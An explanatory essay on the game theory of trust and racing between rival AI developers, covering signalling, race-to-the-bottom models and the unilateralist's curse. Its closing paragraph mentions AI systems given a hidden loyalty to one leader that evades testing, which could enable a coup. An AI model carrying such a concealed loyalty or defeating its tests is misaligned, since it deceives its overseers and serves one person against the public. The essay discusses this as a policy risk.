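# Trust Between Rival Developers of Dangerous Technology: Game Theory of Intentions, Signals and Commitments

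## The problem and the tools needed to analyse it

Companies and states that build powerful artificial intelligence, or other technology that could do great harm, often have good reason to slow down. Testing takes time, and a developer that releases a system before understanding it may do irreversible damage. Suppose two rival developers, A and B, are working on the same technology, and each could pause for six months of safety work. If both pause, both end up with a safer product and neither loses its place. If only A pauses, however, B may get ahead. A therefore needs to know what B wants, but cannot observe it directly. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a fairly exact account of when A should risk pausing.

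The technology is *dual-use*, meaning that the same capability serves both peaceful and harmful ends. A laboratory that can predict how a virus will mutate can prepare a vaccine in advance or pick out a more dangerous strain. A program that finds flaws in software lets its owner repair them or break into other people's computers. An inspector who examines only the capability cannot tell which use the owner intends, so a rival has to judge the owner's intentions. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that when defensive weapons differ from offensive ones, a state can make itself safer without making others less safe. With dual-use technology, the only difference is often what the owner chooses to do with it.

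At the extreme, the owner might use the technology to dominate everyone else. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that its holder can get its way against all rivals and keep that position. Whether AI could give any developer such a lead is uncertain, but the possibility alone changes what a developer risks by pausing. A company that falls a year behind a competitor normally loses sales and tries again with its next product, which a developer cannot do once a rival has a decisive strategic advantage. According to Jervis, a state that cooperates with a partner who cheats risks, at worst, losing its sovereignty.

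### Players, payoffs and types

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. A payoff is a number representing how much a player likes an outcome overall, so it can reflect profit, safety and a clear conscience. Here the players are the two developers, and each can *cooperate*, which means holding back for the sake of safety, or *defect*, which means pressing ahead. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. That assumption matters, because, as Jervis observes, a player who can absorb the loss from being cheated can wait to see what the other does first. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone, though it can still be bad for everybody.

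The payoffs below come from *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020), a laboratory test of a model of reassurance between states. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed that model, beginning with *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000). Each player has a *type*, meaning preferences that the player knows and its rival does not. A *benign* type prefers to return a rival's cooperation, while a *hostile* type prefers to exploit it. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

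Two benign developers:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| A defects | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Two hostile developers:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A benign A wants to do whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 2 from holding back and 1 from pressing ahead. If B presses ahead, A gets −1 from holding back and 0 from pressing ahead. A benign B is in the same position. Leaving aside the case where players choose at random, the game between them has two equilibria, in which both cooperate by holding back or both defect by pressing ahead. Both players prefer to cooperate, but each will defect if it expects the other to. This is a *stag hunt*, or trust dilemma. The name comes from a story of Rousseau's, which Jervis retells, about hunters who catch a stag and eat well if they all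 stay at their posts, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing.

A hostile A has a simpler decision. Against a cooperator it gets 2 from defecting and 1 from cooperating; against a defector it gets 0 from defecting and −1 from cooperating. It therefore defects either way. Two hostile developers end up with 0 each, although both would get 1 if they held back. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Jervis points out that if such players expect to meet again indefinitely, each would give up its power to defect provided the other lost that power too.

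In the remaining case, A is benign and B is hostile. B defects whatever A does, so A's best reply is to defect as well, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A benign developer that does not know its rival's type therefore cannot tell whether it is in a stag hunt, where holding back could benefit it, or facing a rival that is certain to take advantage of it.

A company counts as hostile in this sense if it would happily use a competitor's pause to capture the market, even if it bears that competitor no ill will. Benign and hostile players differ only in whether they would rather return cooperation or exploit it. Both receive a payoff of −1 when a rival exploits them, because Kydd assumes that they value their own security equally.

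The numbers are illustrative. Their order alone determines which game the players are in, but their sizes also affect how confident a benign player must be before it will risk cooperating, which is called its trust threshold. People who fill in such tables for real decisions can leave things out. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. In it, W. G. Nicholson compared three outcomes. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage; if Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off; if both built, they would have spent a lot of money and be roughly where they started. He concluded in favour of building. He never mentioned the outcome in which neither side built, and Jervis remarks that this strongly biased the analysis. That outcome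 is the top-left cell of the table, and without it nobody can tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma.

These works are all about states, and two of their assumptions need checking before the models are applied to companies. The first is that no higher authority can enforce an agreement between the players. Two companies in the same country are subject to courts and regulators, so the model describes them only to the extent that no law already compels both to pause. The second is that each player has a single, settled set of preferences, as in the tables. A company's investors, directors and staff may want quite different things, and they come and go. States have this problem too. Jervis notes that decision makers content with the status quo cannot bind their successors to the same path, and that new leaders may come to power or values may shift. A developer's type is therefore best understood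 as the preferences of whoever controls it at the time.

### Trust as a belief about the rival's preferences

In everyday speech, trusting someone can mean liking them, relying on them or thinking them honest. Kydd's book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) defines trust more narrowly, as the belief that the other side would rather cooperate mutually than exploit one's own cooperation, and mistrust as the opposite belief. Yoder and Haynes express trust as the probability that a player assigns to its rival being benign. If A's trust in B is 0.7, A thinks there is a 70% chance that B would rather return its cooperation than exploit it.

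Trusting B is different from expecting B to cooperate. A hostile developer may keep to a pause for years because it fears how A would respond to a breach, so A could be confident that B will cooperate without trusting B at all. Such cooperation is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet repeatedly with no known end, because each refrains from defecting to keep the other's future cooperation. Once a hostile partner no longer fears the response, it defects, while a benign partner continues for as long as it expects A to cooperate. A developer that gained a decisive strategic advantage would no longer fear punishment by its rivals, so its type would matter a great deal to them.

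Some philosophers would say that even Kydd's belief falls short of real trust. Wheeler (2008) contrasts Kydd's account with that of the philosopher Martin Hollis, who distinguished between predicting that people will not harm us, as passengers do with a pilot, and expecting them to do what is right. Hollis argued that we cannot expect agents who act only on their own preferences to do what is right, because they will keep a promise only until they have a better reason to break it. Wheeler considers this a powerful criticism of Kydd.

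Hollis's worry seems less damaging to the benign type than Wheeler suggests. In the table for two benign developers, neither can do better by exploiting a cooperating rival, so neither needs a sense of duty to keep it from doing so. The worry is much more serious when payoffs can change after the promise, so that a developer that sincerely preferred mutual restraint in January would rather win by June.

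Trust also changes as evidence comes in. The rule for revising a probability is *Bayesian updating*: a player asks how likely each type would have been to do what it has just seen, and shifts its belief towards the type that was more likely to do it. Say that A starts with a trust of 0.5, and thinks that a benign B would publish its safety tests with probability 0.8 and a hostile B with probability 0.4. (These figures are invented.) If B publishes, A's new level of trust is

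(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67.

If B does not publish its tests, the same calculation with 0.2 and 0.6 shows A's trust falling to 0.25. A's trust changes because A expects the two types to publish at different rates. Had A thought both types equally likely to publish, publication would have left its trust at 0.5, however admirable the act.

Benign players can easily look hostile. Political scientists use the term *security dilemma* for situations in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself more secure make other states less secure. Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming law-abiding neighbours. Britain between the wars needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size inevitably threatened any other state with a coast to raid or trade to cut off, whatever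 British ministers intended. Yoder and Haynes stress the role of uncertainty. If benign states knew each other's intentions, they could cooperate without fear of exploitation, and only states with incompatible goals would need to compete. An AI developer that buys more computing power only to avoid falling behind is in a similar position to Britain's, because its rival can see the purchase but not the reason for it.

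### Separating and pooling

How much a player can learn from its rival's conduct depends on whether the two types act differently. A used-car market shows why they sometimes do and sometimes do not. Suppose buyers will pay $6,000 for a sound car and $3,000 for a bad one, half the cars are bad, and only the seller knows which is which. A seller can offer a one-year guarantee, which will cost the seller about $200 in repairs on a sound car and about $4,000 on a bad one. If buyers take the guarantee as proof of a sound car, the owner of a bad one could offer it and sell for $6,000, but would keep only $2,000 after repairs, less than the $3,000 available without it. So only the owners of sound cars offer the guarantee, and buyers are right to believe it. This is a *separating equilibrium*, in which different types act differently and so reveal which type they are.

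If the guarantee lasts only one week, it costs the seller $20 on a sound car and $200 on a bad one. If buyers still took it as proof of a sound car, every owner of a bad car would offer it too. The result is a *pooling equilibrium*, in which both types of seller act alike and buyers learn nothing from the guarantee. Buyers pay about $4,500, the price of an average car, and sellers keep offering the guarantee because buyers would assume that anyone who refused had a bad car. In intermediate cases, owners of bad cars offer the guarantee some of the time, so it gives buyers some information but doesn't make them certain.

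Both kinds of equilibrium occur in Kydd's full game, which has two rounds with different amounts at stake. A developer's pause can work like either guarantee. If a hostile developer would lose more by pausing than it could hope to gain by looking benign, only benign developers will pause, and a rival who sees the pause can trust them. If developers lose almost nothing by pausing, hostile ones will pause too, and A will be as unsure about B as before.

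## Why well-intentioned developers also race

A benign developer holds back if it expects its rival to hold back too. That expectation is hard to sustain when being first brings an advantage, because the rival may overtake during any month spent on testing. Several economists and political scientists have modelled this pressure. In their models, no player wants a disaster, but the players still run a considerable risk of one because each also cares who finishes first.

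### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a number that sums up its talent and resources, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, because the other teams never finish. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

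A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity*. At *e* = 0, the team does not mind which team succeeds. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Even a team of decent people with no hatred for their rival will have high enmity if they believe the rival would misuse the technology.

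Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The leader can then take up to Δ more precautions than the laggard and still win. If the leader's safety is *s* and the laggard accepts defeat, the laggard gets (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and that is also roughly what it would get. Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. So the leader can hold its position only by keeping its safety down to Δ/*e*. In equilibrium:

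winner's safety = Δ/*e* if Δ is smaller than *e*, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose one team has a lead of 0.2, enmity is low at 0.25, and both teams start out completely safe. The laggard gets 0.75 by losing, but it can win and get almost 0.8 by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. The leader then trims its own safety a little to regain first place, and the teams keep cutting in turn until the leader's safety is 0.8 and the laggard's is 0.6. They stop there because the laggard now gets 0.6 whether it overtakes or not. The leader wins, with a 20% chance of disaster. If enmity is 1 instead, the laggard gains nothing from its rival's success, so it keeps cutting until it has no precautions left. The leader then wins with a safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

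The leader would still have won if both teams had stayed completely safe. In the low-enmity case, both would also have done better, with the leader's payoff rising from 0.8 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.6 to 0.75. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same *e*, but the condition for overtaking depends only on the laggard's. A leader's good intentions therefore make the race safer only if the laggard believes in them. If the laggard dreads the leader's victory, even a leader that bears it no ill will must lower its safety to Δ/*e*.

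### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. A team may not know its own capability because it doesn't know how hard AI is to build, even if it knows exactly what staff and equipment it has. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

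| Each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Close finishes are the dangerous ones, and extra teams make them more likely. Information about rivals' progress also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is almost level with a rival knows that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. Without that information, it can only guess whether the cut would help.

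Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. If skill matters enough, adding teams then makes the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to win. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the race is safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes do well to keep their progress secret, but concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

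### When the leader can lose

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop this assumption. They keep the trade-off between safety and performance, but let luck play a part. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*m k*₁) / (exp(*m k*₁) + exp(*m k*₂)),

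where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5, and 88% when *m* is 20. In most cases a more decisive race is a more dangerous one, since there is little point in risking a disaster for an advantage that luck may cancel.

Luck also changes the finding about information. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, the risk is lower when both states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. So openness about capabilities should reduce the risk early in a technology's development, when nobody is sure which line of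 research will work, but may increase it near the end.

In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev encouraged the belief. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. This fits the idea that a state will race if it wrongly thinks it is behind. But the American force grew to more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after the United States knew it was ahead, and ignorance cannot be the whole explanation.

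The atomic bomb has been used as an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the British and American governments had a much better idea of what a bomb required. Spending rose, and the project later went ahead with its first test even though Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered a world war, which would have hurried the work in any case. These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they are too few and too mixed to test it.

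Emery-Xu and colleagues also ask what happens when a loser can cause the disaster, for instance through a test that goes wrong. They find that the race becomes more dangerous overall. Weak states become somewhat more careful, since they could cause a disaster even if they lose. But this is outweighed by the fact that a state's precautions slow it down as much as before, while the outcome now depends partly on its rival's precautions, which gives each state less reason to be careful.

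### Why cheaper safety may not help

Reducing how much precautions slow developers down can fail to make their technology safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains why, using a model by Robert Trager, Emery-Xu, Paolo Bova and two others. The model starts from a curve that gives the best performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough in safety research shifts the curve, so the developer can build a safer system with the same performance or a more powerful one at the old level of risk. People similarly take more chances when seat belts or bicycle helmets make them feel protected. With seat belts, this usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. Among competing developers, the whole benefit can be lost, because any developer that uses the breakthrough for safety falls behind one that uses it for performance.

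The exception is a developer already so close to the limit of possible performance that going further would be too expensive. It has no better use for the breakthrough than safety, so the risk falls. Small improvements in safety therefore help most reliably when developers are already reckless, and may achieve nothing when they are moderately careful. Total risk can even rise in the model, though Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions behind that result too restrictive to matter much in practice.

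### Racing when victory is worth little

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) shows that fear of disaster protects competitors much less than one would think, even when they care far more about survival than about winning. The paper opens with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, who wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. He later settled on a limit of about three chances in a million for that risk, the calculations came out slightly below it, and the work continued.

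Each player in his model decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Loosening them beyond an unknown threshold destroys everyone, so the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest choice anyone makes. If there is no catastrophe, players with looser restrictions are more likely to win, and the parameter α measures how strongly the contest favours them. Each player's payoff is −1 for catastrophe, 0 for losing and π for winning.

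A player that is more careful than its most reckless rival reduces its own chance of winning without making the world safer, since the rival's choice already sets the risk. So it loosens its restrictions until it matches the rival. In every equilibrium without random choices, all players are equally reckless, and how much restraint they can sustain depends on the player that most wants to win. For the same reason, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone abandons all restraint.

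Polborn works out an example in which risk rises in proportion to looseness. In the best equilibrium for *N* players who all value winning at π, the probability of catastrophe is

1 / [1 + (*N*² / (*N* − 1)) × (1 + π/*N*) / (απ)].

When π is 0.1, the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from catastrophe. With two players and α = 3, the probability of catastrophe is about 7%. With α = 30, it is about 42%, and each player's expected payoff is −0.39, compared with 0.05 if both kept the risk negligible. By racing for a prize that neither values very much, both end up far worse off than if neither had won it.

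On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, π = 0.1 corresponds to an enmity of only about 0.09. At that level, the leader in the earlier example, with its lead of 0.2, would be completely safe. If its lead shrank to 0.01, its safety would fall to 0.11. In both models, therefore, low enmity is poor protection when rivals are evenly matched and a small advantage settles the contest.

The two models differ on how the number of developers affects the danger. In Polborn's model, a single developer takes no risk for the sake of winning, two rivals are the worst case, and further rivals reduce the danger as long as π is at most 1. Going from two players to five lowers the 42% to 32%. With more competitors, loosening safety slightly is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe remains just as bad for each of them. Reducing the number of AI developers from five to two would therefore make AI less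 safe in Polborn's model but safer in the other.

### Responsible development as a collective action problem

Markets and courts also affect the payoffs when the rivals are companies. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, ask in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* why firms in other industries do not all race to the bottom on safety. Drug companies, for example, also want to reach the market quickly. They think drug companies hold back probably because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for their failures. They expected these forces to be weaker for AI, because buyers cannot easily judge whether a complex system is safe and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. A company also cannot pay for more damage than its assets cover, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. The race models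 assume that a disaster hurts everyone equally and leave this last problem out.

They conclude that responsible development can be a *collective action problem*: all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. Let a company's payoff be *a* if both it and its rival develop responsibly, *b* if it alone does, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both do. If it puts the probability that its rival will cooperate at *p*, it should cooperate when

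*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

From this inequality they read off five factors that favour cooperation:

- *High trust*: the company is more confident that its rival will cooperate (higher *p*).
- *Shared upside*: mutual cooperation is worth more (higher *a*).
- *Low exposure*: a company that cooperates alone loses less (higher *b*).
- *Low advantage*: a company that exploits its rival's cooperation gains less (lower *c*).
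- *Shared downside*: mutual defection is worse for both (lower *d*).

Trust here means confidence in what the rival will do, whereas Kydd uses the word for a belief about what the rival prefers. A regulator that fined companies for cutting corners would therefore raise trust in the first sense (*p*) without making any company more benevolent. Enmity matters mainly because the worse it would be for a company to see its rival win, the more it stands to lose by being careful alone.

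A policymaker can use the five factors to decide what to try to change, but not how much to change it. Askell and colleagues admit that cooperation comes in degrees, that a company can neglect safety without deciding to, and that companies may disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement.

### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

The worst results require a large gap between winning and losing, which sharing the prize can narrow. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adapts the *Racing to the Precipice* model so that developers agree beforehand that the winner will give part of the prize to good causes. If they pledge half, and value the donations as highly as winning, effective enmity halves. With an initial enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the winner's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4. This works only if the developers believe that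 the winner will pay.

The advantage of being first may also be smaller than it is in the models. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers can learn from a pioneer's research and mistakes, and that in many markets they have done better than the pioneer. If that holds for AI, much of the incentive to race disappears.

All the race models also assume that making a system safer slows its development or makes it weaker. But a test that catches a fault before customers find it may pay for itself, in which case every developer would run it whatever its rivals did. The models apply only to precautions that lose a developer more through delay than they bring in through sales or avoided lawsuits. Nobody has measured how large this group is for AI, and its size could well change as systems become more powerful.

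Finally, the developers in *Racing to the Precipice* and in Polborn's main model choose their safety level only once. Real developers release one system after another and can respond to what their rivals did last time, which, as Askell and colleagues note, generally makes cooperation easier. A single choice is more realistic if one breakthrough could put a developer so far ahead that rivals could never catch up. A lead can also have a different effect in models that unfold over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite one in which a wider gap between the players makes the race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when it is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard will use a risky technology only if it draws level with the leader, provided that hostility between the two is moderate or the laggard's abilities are limited.

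The effects of extra competitors and of information thus depend heavily on the details of the model, so it would be unwise to base policy on any single model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give the same warning about their own model in *Information in risky technology races*. Enmity has a more consistent effect. In each model that varies enmity while developers choose their safety levels, increasing how much developers dread a rival's victory never makes the race safer and usually makes it more dangerous.

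### How distrust produces racing

Enmity depends partly on what a developer believes about its rival. In the earlier example of two teams with a lead of 0.2, the laggard's enmity might be 0.25 if it knew the leader was benign and 1 if it knew the leader was hostile. If its trust is 0.8, its average enmity is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, and the leader's equilibrium safety is 0.5. If its trust is 0.4, its average enmity is 0.7 and the leader's safety drops to about 0.29. The lower trust raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 71%, even though neither team's capabilities or real intentions have changed and both may be benign.

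The laggard sees that the leader has cut its precautions by almost half, and may well conclude that it was right to be suspicious. If so, its trust falls again, its enmity rises, and the leader has to cut further. The leader can make the same mistake when it sees the laggard cutting precautions. Askell and colleagues describe such vicious circles of distrust. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling, though they make that assumption in much of their own analysis.

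Bayesian updating does not justify the laggard's loss of trust, because a benign leader would have made the same cut. The laggard's suspicion left even a benign leader no other way to stay ahead.

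## What a developer's conduct reveals about its intentions

When developer B releases a powerful system after very little testing, its rival A can explain the release by B's aims, its beliefs about the danger or its competence. B may want to win and not care who gets hurt, it may sincerely believe that the system is harmless, or it may have wanted to test the system properly and not known how. A single release is compatible with all three explanations, but A's best response depends on which is right. Evidence of danger might stop a developer that had thought its system harmless, and help with testing might be enough for an incompetent one. Neither would do much to change a developer that already knows the risk and accepts it.

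A can also be wrong about what B did. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) analyses three kinds of uncertainty that can lead to conflict. *Mistrust* is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, *misperception* is an imperfect view of its actions, and *misunderstanding* is uncertainty about what each side believes about the other. If B tested its system for months but kept the results secret, A has misperceived what B did. If B races only because it thinks A regards it as an enemy, the cause may be a misunderstanding, even though A can clearly see that B is racing.

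### Benign, reckless, power-seeking and spiteful developers

Hostile developers can have different motives, and knowing a developer's motive helps to predict what it will do next. A *reckless* developer gives too little weight to the danger, either because it underestimates the danger or because most of the harm would fall on others. It is hostile if it would use a rival's pause to get ahead, but it may become benign once it understands the danger. A *power-seeking* developer values the technology as a means of controlling other people. A *spiteful* developer values its rival's losses for their own sake.

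A little spite is enough to make a benign player hostile. In the table for two benign developers, both get 2 if B returns A's cooperation, while B gets 1 and A gets −1 if B exploits it. Suppose B subtracts from its own payoff a fraction *k* of whatever A gets. Returning A's cooperation is then worth 2 − 2*k* to B, and exploiting it is worth 1 + *k*, so B prefers exploitation once *k* is above one third. If *k* is above 1, B even prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so it would not want any agreement to hold back, however well enforced.

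Most of what an outsider can see fits more than one of these motives:

| Conduct | Benign | Reckless | Power-seeking | Spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races when its rival races | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supports safety rules in public | Often | Sometimes | When it gains by it | When the rules hurt its rival |
| Pauses alone | Sometimes | Rarely | If being trusted is worth the delay | Rarely |
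| Keeps a joint pause that others can check | Yes | While a breach would cost it more | Until it could win by breaking it | While a breach would cost it more |
| Refuses a deal that would make both safer | If it distrusts its rival | If it sees little danger | If the deal limits its power | Often |

Power-seeking developers are the hardest to tell from benign ones, because looking benign helps them gain power. Spite is easier to spot when it leads a developer to accept a loss just to hurt its rival. A rival can infer very little from secrecy, since a benign developer may conceal a dangerous discovery to keep other people from misusing it.

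### Reading conduct with Bayes' rule

Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is hostile, and then sees B racing. Rivalry pushes benign developers to race too, so A estimates that 80% of benign developers would race in B's position, along with all hostile ones. (These percentages, like the others in this example, are invented.) The probability that B is hostile becomes

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.24.

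A has learned very little from conduct that might look damning. The *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that a hostile B would act this way divided by the probability that the other type would, is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Before the race, the odds that B was hostile were 1 to 4. Multiplying them by the ratio gives 1.25 to 4, which is again 24%.

Now take a different situation, in which B could pause on its own for a few months before the race becomes close. Say that 30% of benign developers would do so, but only 5% of hostile ones. If B pauses, the probability that it is benign becomes

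(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.96.

The pause is strong evidence of benign intentions because a benign developer is six times as likely as a hostile one to pause. If B lets the opportunity go by, A's trust falls from 80% to about 75%, since 70% of benign developers would not pause either, compared with 95% of hostile ones. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) argues more generally that any visible act of an AI developer can be a signal, and that the meaning of a signal depends partly on the signals the developer could have sent instead.

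Repeated decisions to race are weaker evidence of hostility if the same pressure lies behind them all. A benign developer that had to race in March because its rival was close will probably have to race in June as well. If each decision were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, seven of them would raise the probability of hostility from 20% to about 54%. With a shared cause, the increase would be smaller.

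The 5% is the weakest figure in the pause example because it depends on how A will respond. If A drops its guard whenever B pauses, a hostile B gains more by pausing, so more hostile developers will pause. If 15% of them do, a pause raises A's trust only to 89%. If 30% do, it leaves A's trust at 80%. In Kydd's two-round game, as Yoder and Haynes describe it, hostile players imitate benign ones when initial trust is high and little is at stake in the first round. They cooperate in that round, then exploit their partner in the second, when more is at stake.

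A signal can therefore lose its value because people rely on it. Rosenstock applies this to AI developers' statements of ethical principles, which cannot show good intent unless the developers also behave well. But she warns against treating every misleading signal as an attempt to deceive, because a company may not have intended to signal anything.

### The most optimistic developer goes first

Even if every developer is benign, the one that goes ahead with a dangerous project is unlikely to be typical. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone, and each of whom could take an irreversible step. If the step is harmful, the agent most likely to take it is the one that most underestimates the harm. The resulting bias towards action is called the *unilateralist's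 curse*.

In their model, the step has a true value *V*, which nobody knows. Each of *N* agents makes an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If *V* is negative and each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be positive, the probability that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has about a 16% chance of mistakenly going ahead, and the chance that at least one does is 29% with two agents, 50% with four, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. This happens even though none of them is selfish and their estimates are unbiased. If one of five developers releases something dangerous, A can conclude that the developer was probably more optimistic than the others, but has little reason to think it was hostile.

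Bostrom and colleagues give the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible example. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. A German official who learned of the British project would have been unlikely to guess that it began with a man who had such moral reservations.

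The curse also works in reverse when a project needs everyone to take part. Suppose a joint pause by five developers would have a true value of +1, but any of them can ruin it by refusing. Each has the same 16% chance of wrongly thinking the pause harmful, so it fails 58% of the time. A refusal to join is therefore also weak evidence of hostility. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council may reflect honest disagreement about the common good, though others presumably reflect national interest.

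Agents who know about the curse can correct for it without communicating. If *V* comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, two agents do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. Agents can also vote, or agree to wait. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The suspension held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where participants agreed on guidelines for the work.

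The model fits AI developers only in part. It assumes that the agents' errors are independent, but developers who read the same research may all make the same mistake. If their errors were identical, five developers would be no more likely than one to go ahead. The model also assumes that the value of the step does not depend on who takes it, but competing developers usually care a great deal about who does.

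Bostrom and colleagues concede, as an objection to their own advice, that many people have defied their peers and done good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed with leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have been useful only because people were otherwise too deferential. Even if lone actors have mostly done good, they are still likely to be more optimistic than those who held back.

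### Who ends up in charge

People who want power are more likely to seek it, so leaders are not a random sample of the population. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann discuss four traits known as the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They think people with high levels of these traits may be over-represented among business, military and political leaders, perhaps because the traits often come with an obsession with power or fame. If one person in 50 had such a personality, and these people were five times as likely as others to become leaders, they would make up about 9% of leaders. A should therefore assign a higher prior probability of malevolence to the head of a powerful developer than to a random person.

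Conduct is an especially poor guide to the most dangerous of these people. The people doctors diagnose have often committed crimes or sought help for severe problems. Someone equally callous but with good self-control can avoid both, and has good reason to appear kind. Althaus and Baumann point out that many dictators passed themselves off as selfless visionaries. They would like researchers to develop tests of malevolence that nobody could cheat, perhaps using brain scans. They acknowledge that this would take substantial scientific progress, and that a government could misuse the tests to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

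Althaus and Baumann's evidence is limited because judging the personality of a dead leader is difficult, and historians may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. They call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as wars between great powers, fairly weak. They also warn that people are too ready to see their political opponents as evil and to overlook the misdeeds of their own side. This bias can make an observer too suspicious of an honest rival and too trusting of a charming ally.

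Advanced AI could make a power-seeking leader much more dangerous. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe that anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to carry out orders. AI systems could replace these people and be loyal to one leader alone. The head of an AI project might build in a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and a few people inside a company or government might have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. These arguments concern what future systems might allow, so past coups can test them only indirectly. If they are right, a leader's good record is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who has behaved well while depending on thousands of other people may behave differently once that dependence ends.

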